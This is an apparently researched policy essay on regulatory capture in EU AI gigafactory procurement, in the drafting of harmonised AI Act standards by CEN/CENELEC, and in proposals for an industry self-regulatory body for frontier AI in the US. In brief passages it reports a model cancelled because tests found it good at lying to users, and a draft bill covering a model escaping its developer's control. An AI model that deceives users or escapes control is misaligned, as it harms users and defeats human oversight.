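The regulation requires a consortium to choose its suppliers by a fair and open tender only if none of its members is a supplier, even though the risk of self-dealing is greater when one is. If a consortium does include a supplier, the contract for the site must instead contain "enhanced conflict-of-interest safeguards", which the regulation does not define.

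Buying computing time at a fixed price limits the damage if a consortium overpays one of its own members for servers. The other investors lose money first, and taxpayers lose only if the bidders built the excess into their prices. Inflated equipment costs would also raise the amount of EU support allowed under the 17% ceiling, but the fixed sums for each site limit what a consortium could gain that way. The main protection is therefore competition between bidders, which will be weak if only three or four consortia compete for the three large sites.

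Preferential treatment of customers is harder to detect. Each site must send the board a yearly audit report and data on the EU's computing time. The regulation does not require the same report for the time sold to others, so the board might not learn that a partner was paying less than the public for the same service. A rule that the public pays no more than any comparable customer of the site would help, if auditors could see all the contracts.

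### Governments that want a site

A government can be a bidder, a buyer and a judge in the competition for Europe's AI gigafactories. Spain's government belongs to a bidding consortium with the Catalan government, Banco Santander, the construction company ACS, Telefónica and Multiverse. Spain is also one of 18 states that will jointly buy computing time, and it has a seat on the board that will choose the winners. In October, five weeks before a general election, the minister responsible said that Spain would host one of the first gigafactories.

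Independent experts and a financial institution evaluate the bids against published criteria, and the board needs a broad majority to approve the result. Spain has about 11% of the EU's population, so it cannot approve its own bid or block a decision alone. Several states that each want a site could still agree to support each other's bids.

The board must adopt rules on conflicts of interest, but the voting formula makes it hard for states to withdraw from votes. The thresholds count all 27 EU states, so withdrawing has the same effect as voting against. If Germany, France and Spain withdrew from a vote because they had bids, the remaining states would have about 55% of the population and could not approve anything. The experts' published scores would be a better safeguard, because observers could see whether the board had followed them.

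States may already have influenced the design. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025) records that in November 2025 national governments, negotiating in the Council, changed the Commission's proposal so that one gigafactory could spread across several sites or countries. The document still described gigafactories as having more than 100,000 advanced chips, but under the tender four of the seven need only the equivalent of 75,000 H100s. An opinion article, Il Riformista's *Il massimo di sovranità che l’Europa può permettersi sull’IA*, argues that the original idea resembled CERN, the shared European physics laboratory, and that the capacity has been split up because each government wants a return at home.

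The criticism is plausible, but spreading sites out also reduces the strain on any one electricity grid and gives more countries a reason to contribute. Training the largest models would be easier at a single site, but several sites could serve many smaller users just as well.

### Non-European cloud and chip companies

American companies could become important to the gigafactories without controlling any of them. The tender requires European control of the lead member and European operation of the core systems. It also asks bidders for plans to run a European software system within four years of opening. But large cloud companies may take part, especially in the early phase, and may rent capacity as "anchor customers", whose long contracts help finance the site. Services they sell from this capacity can be exempt from the tender's European sovereignty rules, although user screening still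 applies.

The think tank Open Future's article *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that the companies with enough demand to keep gigafactories in business are probably the ones Europe wants to depend on less. It cites a European Commission assessment which found that European data-centre operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts repay the investment faster. A gigafactory consortium could therefore favour these companies for commercial reasons, without any lobbying.

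Chips will also come mostly from American designers. The EU signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help consortia obtain hardware, and linked the letters to its trade agreement with the United States. EuroHPC may also negotiate framework contracts for chips that all the consortia could use. That would help the buyers negotiate better prices, but could leave one supplier providing the chips for the whole programme.

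European companies have lobbied against this openness. In March 2026 the European AI Forum sent a letter to the board and the Commission, *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), asking EuroHPC to exclude consortia dominated by non-European cloud providers. The Forum also wanted capacity reserved for European users, with priority for start-ups, small firms and researchers, and advance approval for any use by non-European entities. It also requested flexible payment schedules for states and more time to use EU recovery funds.

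The European AI Forum represents more than 3,000 AI entrepreneurs, many of whom would gain from priority access and from keeping larger competitors out. So it is also a concentrated interest, even though its requests fit the official aim of European sovereignty. An evaluator should ask whether closing the sites to foreign customers would help researchers or leave too few customers to pay for the buildings.

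The tender met the Forum's requests only in part. Public payments are spread over several years, roughly as it had asked, but the sites are open to users worldwide. A public body made up of the Commission and the states funding the site must approve agreements with non-European entities, but only those that might raise security or strategic concerns.

### Applying the three tests

The purpose of the EU's share of gigafactory computing time is clear, because the regulation lists who may use it free and requires the board to correct serious imbalances. The purpose of the remaining time is much less clear. Under the regulation, the sites are meant to serve European researchers, companies and public bodies and to strengthen both competitiveness and sovereignty. Renting half a site to an American cloud company might help competitiveness by keeping the site open, but undermine sovereignty.

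No consortium has won a contract and no gigafactory has allocated any computing time, so there are no decisions to compare with that purpose. The reduction in minimum size changes the design, but it does not clearly depart from the charter, which sets no ideal number of sites. The Council's published list of changes does not identify which government asked for each one, so there is also little evidence about their causes. EuroHPC's gigafactory programme carries a substantial risk of capture, mostly through consortium partners, but there is no evidence yet that anyone has captured it.

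The lack of bids could provide the first real test, since a similar lack led South Korea to loosen its terms. The changes announced to the European tender so far affect only its deadlines. If EuroHPC later relaxed the conflict-of-interest rules or cut the public's share of computing time to attract bidders, outsiders could compare the new terms with those of July 2026, which would be the baseline for the second test. The companies' refusal to bid would then be strong evidence for the third test.

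## Who writes Europe's AI safety standards?

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the technical rules that firms will use to comply with the EU's AI Act. They do not publish who sits on the drafting committee, whereas EuroHPC publishes which governments vote on its board. The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards institutes, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, which companies pay to join.

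### How a private standard gains legal weight

Most of the AI Act concerns "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run power networks. The Act requires their makers to manage risks, control the quality of their data and allow human oversight. In February 2026 the European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, how standards for these duties gain legal weight:

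1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a formal request. It sent its first for the AI Act in May 2023 and replaced it in 2025.
2. Experts write the drafts in Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021.
3. The national institutes collect public comments on each finished draft.
4. The national institutes vote on the final text.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the law and its own request. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
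6. From then on, any firm that follows the standard gets the Act's presumption of compliance.

If a standard proves inadequate, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can withdraw the standard's citation. A firm may ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, but few will want the extra work and legal risk. Most makers of high-risk systems are allowed to assess their own products, so in practice they often use the standard to check their own compliance.

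In October 2026, EN 18286:2026 became the first AI standard to complete this path. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), it covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to control how it designs and checks its systems.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard (one that the Commission has requested and cited) forms part of EU law, although a private body wrote it. The Commission must therefore monitor the drafting in detail. It accepts this duty but says it has no power over technical content as long as a standard satisfies the law. Its main power is to refuse to cite a standard. The AI Act also lets it write "common specifications" if the standards fall short, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

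### Who may sit, speak and vote

| Participant | Role in drafting | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and consultancies | Experts join working groups through national institutes | Indirect, through national delegations |
| Consumer, labour, environmental and small-business groups | Experts join working groups directly | None |
| European Commission | Seven officials observe and advise | None |
| National delegations | Take positions agreed at home | Yes |

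Working groups decide by consensus, so an expert without a vote can still change a draft. National delegations make the strategic decisions and vote on finished drafts. A committee of members of the national standards institute sets each delegation's position, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees.

Membership fees are a minor expense for a multinational. Time is a larger burden, since experts may work on a standard for years, and they usually pay for their own travel. Natalia Giorgi, who follows the work for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), says that taking part in meetings and gathering feedback is a full-time job. Another expert, from a non-profit, waited nine months for access to the documents.

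The EU pays part of these costs for four organisations it recognises as representing groups with less money. On average, it grants €1.37 million a year to the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS, €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards. These grants cover all their work on standards, from toys to machinery. If one full-time expert costs €100,000 a year, ETUC's grant pays for fewer than four.

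The four organisations have some influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness and ANEC has experts in every working group, while ECOS mostly observes.

### Counting the committee

For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to work out who sits on JTC 21. Its researchers compiled 143 names, most of them by searching LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee or whom other members described as belonging to it. The few others came from conference pages and similar sources.

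| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together supplied 55% of the people listed. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, most of which had one representative each. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

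The list is incomplete, since the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, industry's share would be between 39%, if none of the missing 57 worked for industry, and 68%, if all of them did. The list may also overrepresent consultants, who have more reason than civil servants to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect such a bias, and several people on the committee told it that the list looked accurate.

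According to the European Commission, a March 2025 survey by JTC 21's inclusiveness group found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This seems to contradict both the earlier study and the Commission's own *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), in which it had accepted two months before that industry still supplied most participants.

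The counts may differ partly because they treat consultants differently. If the 24 consultants on Corporate Europe Observatory's list had called themselves independent, the non-industry share of that list would rise from 45% to 62%. Outsiders can't check whether they did, because the results are on a private platform and the Commission gave no response rate. The committee has also grown. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts it at more than 300 experts from over 20 countries.

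A headcount is a poor measure of influence. An official on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, although a delegation's head must present the position agreed at home. One expert described hearing nearly the same opinion from people from seven countries, then realising that they "all have the same line manager". These accounts come from a few insiders, many of them anonymous, but the rules do allow one company's employees to sit in several national delegations.

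The national committees matter more for the final votes, and some publish their membership lists. Industry held more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Two of the 89 British members came from civil society.

### Did industry's numbers change the text?

The clearest dispute to follow is over the meaning of "risk".

The Commission's 2023 request, like the Act, concerned harm to people. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe*, the request asked for standards that would help minimise risks to safety and to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination.

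JTC 21 had an existing standard to draw on, however. The global standards bodies ISO and IEC already had one for managing AI inside an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited. In that standard, risk means risk to the organisation. Suppose a company's software misreads the scans of a small group of patients. Repairing it would cost €2 million, and the company expects to pay €200,000 in claims if it does nothing. A company that counts only risks to itself could reasonably leave the fault unrepaired. Under the AI Act, the harm to the patients is what matters.

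An expert who sat on both the European and the global committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality-management standard. The same Microsoft employee also edited JTC 21's work on this subject. Other experts objected, and the committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and replacing the rest. The argument delayed the work by more than a year.

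The Commission then assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable, partly because of its concept of risk. EN 18286, which the Commission cited in October 2026, is the European replacement. The Commission is very unlikely to have accepted the same concept of risk in EN 18286.

Industry had the numbers, the money and the editor's post, but it lost on this point. By the second test, there was no lasting shift away from the Act. The same expert said that nobody had challenged the organisational definition of risk in the global committee, where industry is more dominant, until it came up in JTC 21. JTC 21's more mixed membership may explain this. But unlike the global committee, JTC 21 was also drafting for a law that defined its purpose, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

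This was probably an easy case for the Commission, because the conflict with the Act was plain. It would have more trouble where the Act doesn't settle the question. Under Article 9, the risk that remains after a company has taken precautions must be "acceptable", but the Act sets no numerical limit. In January 2025 the Commission published a draft of its revised request which, according to *Standardised bias?*, acknowledged that fundamental rights are difficult to put into technical standards.

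The draft standard on bias had the same difficulty. Davenport, who leads the working group responsible for it, outlines the draft in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. The outline covers ways to find and reduce bias in data, but the heading for measures of bias carries the note "help welcomed".

Whether a standard requires an outcome or only a process can decide whether a product passes. Suppose a recruitment system shortlists 30% of the men who apply and 20% of equally qualified women. It would fail a standard that required women's rate to be at least 80% of men's, because the ratio is 67%, but it could pass unchanged under one that required the company to measure the gap, record it and consider remedies. The committee's former chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards tend to focus on process more than outcomes, which makes it harder to enforce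 an outcome. If the final standards set no thresholds, that could reflect industry pressure, engineers' habits or uncertainty about the right number.

International standards are another route for influence over European ones. About 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's are direct copies of ISO and IEC ones. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 had under way in late 2024 closely resembled global ones. Company employees edited six of the seven global texts with a listed editor. Others besides American companies benefit. In November 2026 China's market regulator said that Europe had adopted a global standard on AI data quality whose drafting China had led, according to 24 Chasa's *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект*. An adopted standard gains special status under the AI Act only if the Commission cites it, and ISO/IEC 42001 would have failed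 at that stage.

### Are standards faster, more expert and more open?

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue for governing AI mainly through private standards. They say that the people who write standards are closer to the technology than legislators are and can respond faster when it changes. They add that the process is open to companies, academics and civil society, and that a standard can apply across borders. They concede that industry may capture standards bodies, but argue that standard-setting should be compared with legislation as it actually works, which is also open to capture, rather than with an ideal institution that nobody can build.

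Their claim about expertise is the strongest. The Commission could not have written these standards with the dozen or so officials who reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The claim about speed is weak for Europe. The first AI standard took 41 months from request to citation, while the AI Act took 40 months from its proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. Some of the delay was the legislators' fault. The Commission requested the standards before they had finished the Act, so the experts had to draft for a law that was still changing.

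The process is partly open. Anyone can comment on a finished draft, and civil-society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the texts. But Mueller and Yoo also rely on competition, in which firms choose among rival voluntary standards and the best ones spread. The EU's system largely removes that competition, because only a cited standard brings the legal presumption. A firm that prefers a stricter, uncited standard cannot get the same protection from it.

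Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts about international standards, using bias in large language models as their example. The interviewees praised the established standards bodies for their reputation and careful procedures, but saw problems with participation, speed and questions of value. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that these bodies should handle well-understood problems and leave the newest technical questions to more agile partners. This is sensible for testing methods, but it doesn't settle who should decide how much discrimination is acceptable, since a faster institution would have no better claim to that decision.

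The strongest objection to relying on standards concerns this kind of decision. Giorgi accepts that standards are useful for technical detail, but argues that "you can't give [decisions about] fundamental rights to private organisations". An engineer may know better than anyone how to measure an error rate, but that expertise does not settle how many wrongly rejected job applicants are too many, and her employer has a financial interest in the answer. Legislators have no special knowledge of this either, but voters can remove them from office.

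### The deadlines that waited for the standards

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, partly so that standards could be ready, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains. Systems used in areas such as employment, education and policing now have until December 2027 instead of August 2026. AI used as a safety component in regulated products has until August 2028, a year later than planned.

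The evidence doesn't show that anyone delayed JTC 21 on purpose, though some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of doing so. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the work by a year, but companies that wanted a ready-made global standard could have believed that adopting it would save time. The committee was also trying to turn fundamental rights into technical requirements for the first time. Small firms suffer from the uncertainty caused by the delay.

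Even so, legislators create a bad incentive when they let a duty wait for its standard. Anyone who can slow the drafting can then postpone the duty, which leaves the people it is meant to protect waiting longer. The Commission could have weakened this incentive by preparing common specifications to apply on the original date, but it chose to consider issuing guidance instead.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took exceptional steps to speed up the work. They let a small group of experts who were already active finish the most delayed drafts, and allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if the national institutes had approved it at the public-comment stage. These steps probably saved months. But they also favoured people who could already afford to take part, and skipping the vote removed delegations' last chance to reject a text after seeing the final changes.

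### What outsiders can see

Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis of "risk" for most other clauses, because CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents private. Their code of conduct also limits what participants can reveal about who else took part. Even the Commission says it can see only which national institute appointed each expert, not who employs them.

A second court ruling, *Public.Resource.Org* in March 2024, opened part of the process. The Court of Justice held that the public has an overriding interest in access to harmonised standards because they are part of EU law. The Commission argues that the ruling does not cover drafts or minutes, because a draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the EU's Official Journal. It also argues that releasing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money from selling standards.

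Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public may see minutes and lists of participants. On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the standards bodies' work on AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

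The complainants wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude every company that makes AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. This is a good objection to banning conflicted experts, but a much weaker one to publishing their employers and, for consultants, their clients. In the Hydrolevel case, the letter caused harm while buyers did not know that a competitor had helped to write it.

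### Changing the standards law

The regulation behind this system dates from 2012, and the Commission published an evaluation of it in June 2025. ANEC wants it revised so that legislators define the essential requirements themselves and the Commission's requests are clear and complete before drafting begins. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, goes further and proposes a ban on using standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights.

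BEUC's rule would take the hardest judgements away from JTC 21, but somebody would still have to make them. Legislators wrote "acceptable" into the Act without a threshold and might do so again. If they did, the choice would probably fall to Commission officials, whose registered meetings on AI in 2023 were mostly with industry. These officials would be more accountable than JTC 21, since their decisions can be challenged in court and in Parliament, but they would need a way to hear from people other than developers.

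ANEC's proposal seems easier to carry out. For the bias standard, the Commission could state in its request which groups a company must compare and the largest gap allowed between them, and leave the engineers to specify how to measure it. If a later draft widened the permitted gap, it would be easy to see that it departed from the request. Publishing the names of the experts' employers would help explain such a change, and it would not reduce CEN and CENELEC's sales.

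## Would a self-regulatory body for frontier AI be captured?

When large American companies pushed Europe to adopt a standard that covered only risks to the organisation, the European Commission had the power to reject it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning an American standards body that no government would oversee. Earlier proposals, including Google's, would have put such a body under a federal agency.

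### The proposals of 2026

In April, Mark Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, proposed a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) for frontier developers in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). He argued that competition puts any company that takes extra time over safety at a disadvantage. Anthropic had recently dropped a safety promise about new models, explaining that its competitors were "blazing ahead". Under Thomas's plan, Congress would make every frontier developer join a body like FINRA, which regulates US stockbrokers, so that all faced the same rules. The Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary group that included every major developer except xAI, would become that body.

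The government soon gave companies a reason to want settled rules. At the start of June, President Trump signed an order that lets developers choose to show officials a new model up to 30 days before its first release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, according to National Law Review's *The Trump AI Executive Order* (2026). Then export controls led Anthropic to disable its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Officials lifted both restrictions after private negotiations.

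Each of the three companies published a plan in June. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* asked for a binding federal framework. Its main requirement was a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. The Institute for Security and Technology's markup, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), noted that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted something closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to stop a model from the first day. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* was the only plan to copy FINRA. It proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization" that industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise.

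Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, gave the idea its widest audience on 14 July. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for a federally overseen standards body that would test models for dangerous abilities. Testing would be voluntary at first. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator reporting to the SEC, which supervises FINRA. Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan, and it remained unclear who would fund the body or what it would test.

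The administration also circulated a draft executive order to create an SRO, as The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the order's delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry before the government stepped in.

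On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. All the more specific details come from unnamed sources. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify what the developers' existing voluntary promises require, and decide who qualifies as an independent auditor, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. The working group had not agreed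 on whether the body should run its own tests.

The federal government has not filled the gap since then. Tam's *United States* explains that by late November Congress had passed none of the bills that would make safety rules mandatory. On 4 December executives from the three companies, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon joined King Charles at Buckingham Palace to launch a set of AI principles. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles are not meant to shape a future regulatory system. Hassabis, who stopped running Google's AI work in August but still chairs DeepMind, was their best-known industry supporter.

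### How the designs differ

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), published at the end of July, gives the most detailed design for such a body. It differs from the April version in two ways that matter for capture. Developers would together elect a few governors, whereas in the April version every member firm had a seat on the board. This makes it harder for one company to push a rule that suits only itself. Funding would come from a charge on compute providers instead of from the developers.

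| | FINRA | Thomas, July | Hassabis | Treasury-backed plan (reported) | Standards Authority (reported) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Every brokerage firm | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Nobody at first; later, testing for every frontier model sold in the US | Unclear | Undecided |
| Who pays | Member firms | Providers of computing power | Mostly industry | Unclear | Not reported |
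| Who sits on the board | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Independent majority of two or three seats | Independent majority, plus industry, government and open-source members | Not reported | Undecided |
| Who supervises | SEC | New agency built from part of CAISI | Federal government | SEC | Nobody, for now |
| What happens after a failure | Fines, suspension or expulsion | No release, with appeals to the board, the supervisor and the courts | No penalty at first; later, no US release | Unclear | No powers set out |
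| Who draws the membership line | Congress | The supervisor | The body itself | Unclear | The body itself |

The independent majority in Hassabis's proposal comes from an interview in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. His essay mentions only independent experts and open-source representatives. Google's June plan is similar, and Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, described the plan's audits as voluntary.

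The last row of the table may matter most for capture, because whoever decides which companies count as frontier developers decides who must obey the rules and who can vote on them. Thomas gives this decision to the supervisor because existing members would want to draw the line to their own advantage. Hassabis lets the standards body choose the benchmarks that make a model "frontier-class", and the Standards Authority would reportedly do the same. The Authority's founders could exclude a critic while they write the rules, then change the benchmarks so that the critic has to follow them. Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, according to 李, but could fall under the standards later. They may welcome the exemption now but regret it once the rules are hard to change.

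Who gets a vote also depends on what the threshold measures. A company with one model trained on 2 × 10²⁶ operations, little revenue and a research budget of $600 million would be a voting member under Thomas's threshold. Anthropic's June framework would exclude it, because the framework covers a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A new company therefore has reason to prefer Thomas's threshold if it wants to influence the rules and Anthropic's if it wants to avoid them.

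### Would the members write weak rules?

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) compare a developer-funded evaluator to credit-rating agencies, which are paid by the companies they rate. That model lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They also doubt that a majority of public governors is enough to prevent capture, because of "composition drift": public governors can acquire new conflicts of interest over time, so the board can move toward industry while the number of public seats stays the same. Critics of FINRA, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, say it already favours the firms that fund it.

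Thomas replies that developers would gain from rules stricter than any of them would adopt alone. This is plausible, but it doesn't mean members would choose rules as strict as the public needs. Suppose each developer is deciding how long to test a new model and faces the following costs and benefits.

| | Cost if it waits alone | Cost if all developers wait | Harm to itself avoided | Harm to others avoided |
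|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week of testing | $25 million | $5 million | $8 million | $30 million |
| Three more weeks | $75 million | $15 million | $2 million | $20 million |

No developer would choose on its own to wait even a week for testing, because it would lose $25 million in sales to avoid $8 million in harm to itself. If a rule binds everyone, that week costs each developer only $5 million, so all the members vote for it. They would vote against the other three weeks, which would cost each of them $15 million and save it $2 million. The public would want all four weeks, since the last three prevent $22 million of harm in total. In this example, self-regulation produces one week of testing, which is better than none but only a quarter of the right amount. The independent governors would have to secure the other three weeks.

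The benefit also depends on the rules binding every developer. If a large competitor stays outside, what members lose by waiting moves back toward the first column, and they may give up the first week as well. American developers face this problem with Chinese models whatever they agree among themselves. Thomas and Hassabis would both apply the rules to foreign models used in the United States, though Thomas concedes that a determined individual could get around them.

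Thomas also expects rivals to want each other inspected, because a given rule will cost some developers more than others. That should help with enforcement against one company, but much less with a test that is too easy for all of them. Nasdaq dealers, for example, left a profitable convention unchallenged for years. Thomas's stronger safeguard is a supervisor that can demand a rule on a named subject by a fixed date and write its own if the response is inadequate.

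Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads the safety research organisation LawZero, objected to the voluntary start. He told reporters that he understood its practical appeal but that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). He also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Hassabis proposes making testing mandatory once the method has proved "effective and robust", but his essay sets no date and does not specify who would decide. If the developers on the board had to agree, they might never approve a test that their models kept failing.

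Events in September supported Bengio. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, the first time a developer had withheld a major model. Anthropic had been one of the most vocal supporters of outside testing. In the same month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own tests had found the model good at lying to users. Companies will sometimes hold back a product when no rule requires it, but outsiders cannot rely on them to allow testing.

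### Would the rules shut out rivals?

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, fears the opposite problem. In September he accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere competes with them, so it has an interest in the dispute. But Gomez did not object to safety rules as such, and wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Consistent with that position, Cohere signed an international declaration in November committing it to common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. Google and Meta did not.

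Thomas thinks this risk is smaller in AI than in stockbroking, since models that already cost billions of dollars leave compliance costs too small to matter. His own threshold weakens the argument. If a chip like Nvidia's H100 manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training and rents for $3 an hour, a model at the threshold takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

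and costs about $210 million. A testing regime that costs $20 million per model would add nearly 10% to that bill. It would add 0.4% for a developer that spends $5 billion. So Thomas is right about the largest companies, and less so about those that have just become members.

Some rules could exclude a competitor without burdening the other members. Suppose the body required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model within 24 hours. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could comply easily because they run their main models on computers they control. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded, so the rule would end its business model. The rule might still be a good one if the model could help someone make a biological weapon. To judge whether the rule protected the public or just excluded a competitor,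 an outsider would need to know whether the body could justify the level of danger at which the rule applied, and whether it had considered narrower rules.

The designs treat open-source developers differently. Hassabis reserves places on the board for open-source representatives and exempts all models below the frontier. Thomas keeps companies that deploy open-weight models out of the SRO and has the supervisor write their rules. This denies them a vote but keeps their competitors from regulating them. For a small open-source company, which would probably hold one seat among a dozen or more, Thomas's arrangement seems safer, provided the supervisor is competent and listens to it. The Standards Authority offers neither protection so far. Some people in the industry already worry that it will become a barrier to open-source developers, according to 李.

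Eastland and Cook reported that the Treasury-backed plan was meant to appease both AI companies and Wall Street firms worried about AI-driven hacking, and that both groups would help set the standards. Banks would have good reason to insist on strict cybersecurity tests, because weak ones would hurt them. They have no special reason to care about biological risks, or about whether a small developer can afford the tests.

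### Would it hold off legislation?

A private body can also serve its members by making a law seem unnecessary. 李 recounts that one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that a new organisation would solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes create one to answer public concern. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* proposes a government regulator that would set the standards itself, using industry practice as one source among several, and could never lower a standard once it was in force.

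There is some evidence against this suspicion. The three companies first wanted federal oversight, but the White House told them to agree among themselves. All three have published plans that require legislation to work fully. Some of the companies' representatives still hope for a formal relationship with the government later, according to Asianet Newsable. Meta and Nvidia, which are not founders of the new body, opposed the draft executive order most fiercely.

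Anthropic has written a bill, and its content shows why a company's general support for regulation is weak evidence of how strict the regulation would be. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would let the government stop a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that the model would soon cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. This power is much narrower than that of the agency Amodei had described in the summer. Requiring a court order protects companies from the kind of sudden restriction that Anthropic suffered in June, so there is a respectable reason for the change as well as a self-interested one.

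The draft would also override some state laws, and a private body could help developers argue for that. California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026, New York's follows in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. These laws don't depend on the Standards Authority, and it has not slowed the states down. Thomas openly presents his SRO as part of a bargain in which supporters of faster development get a single national law in place of state ones, while supporters of safety get binding rules. A voluntary body provides only the industry's half of the safety rules, with no obligation to obey them. If its founders cite it when asking Congress to override the states, the accusation that it exists to hold off legislation will be much stronger. A reporter or researcher could check this by comparing what each founder asked of legislators before the launch with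 what it asks afterwards.

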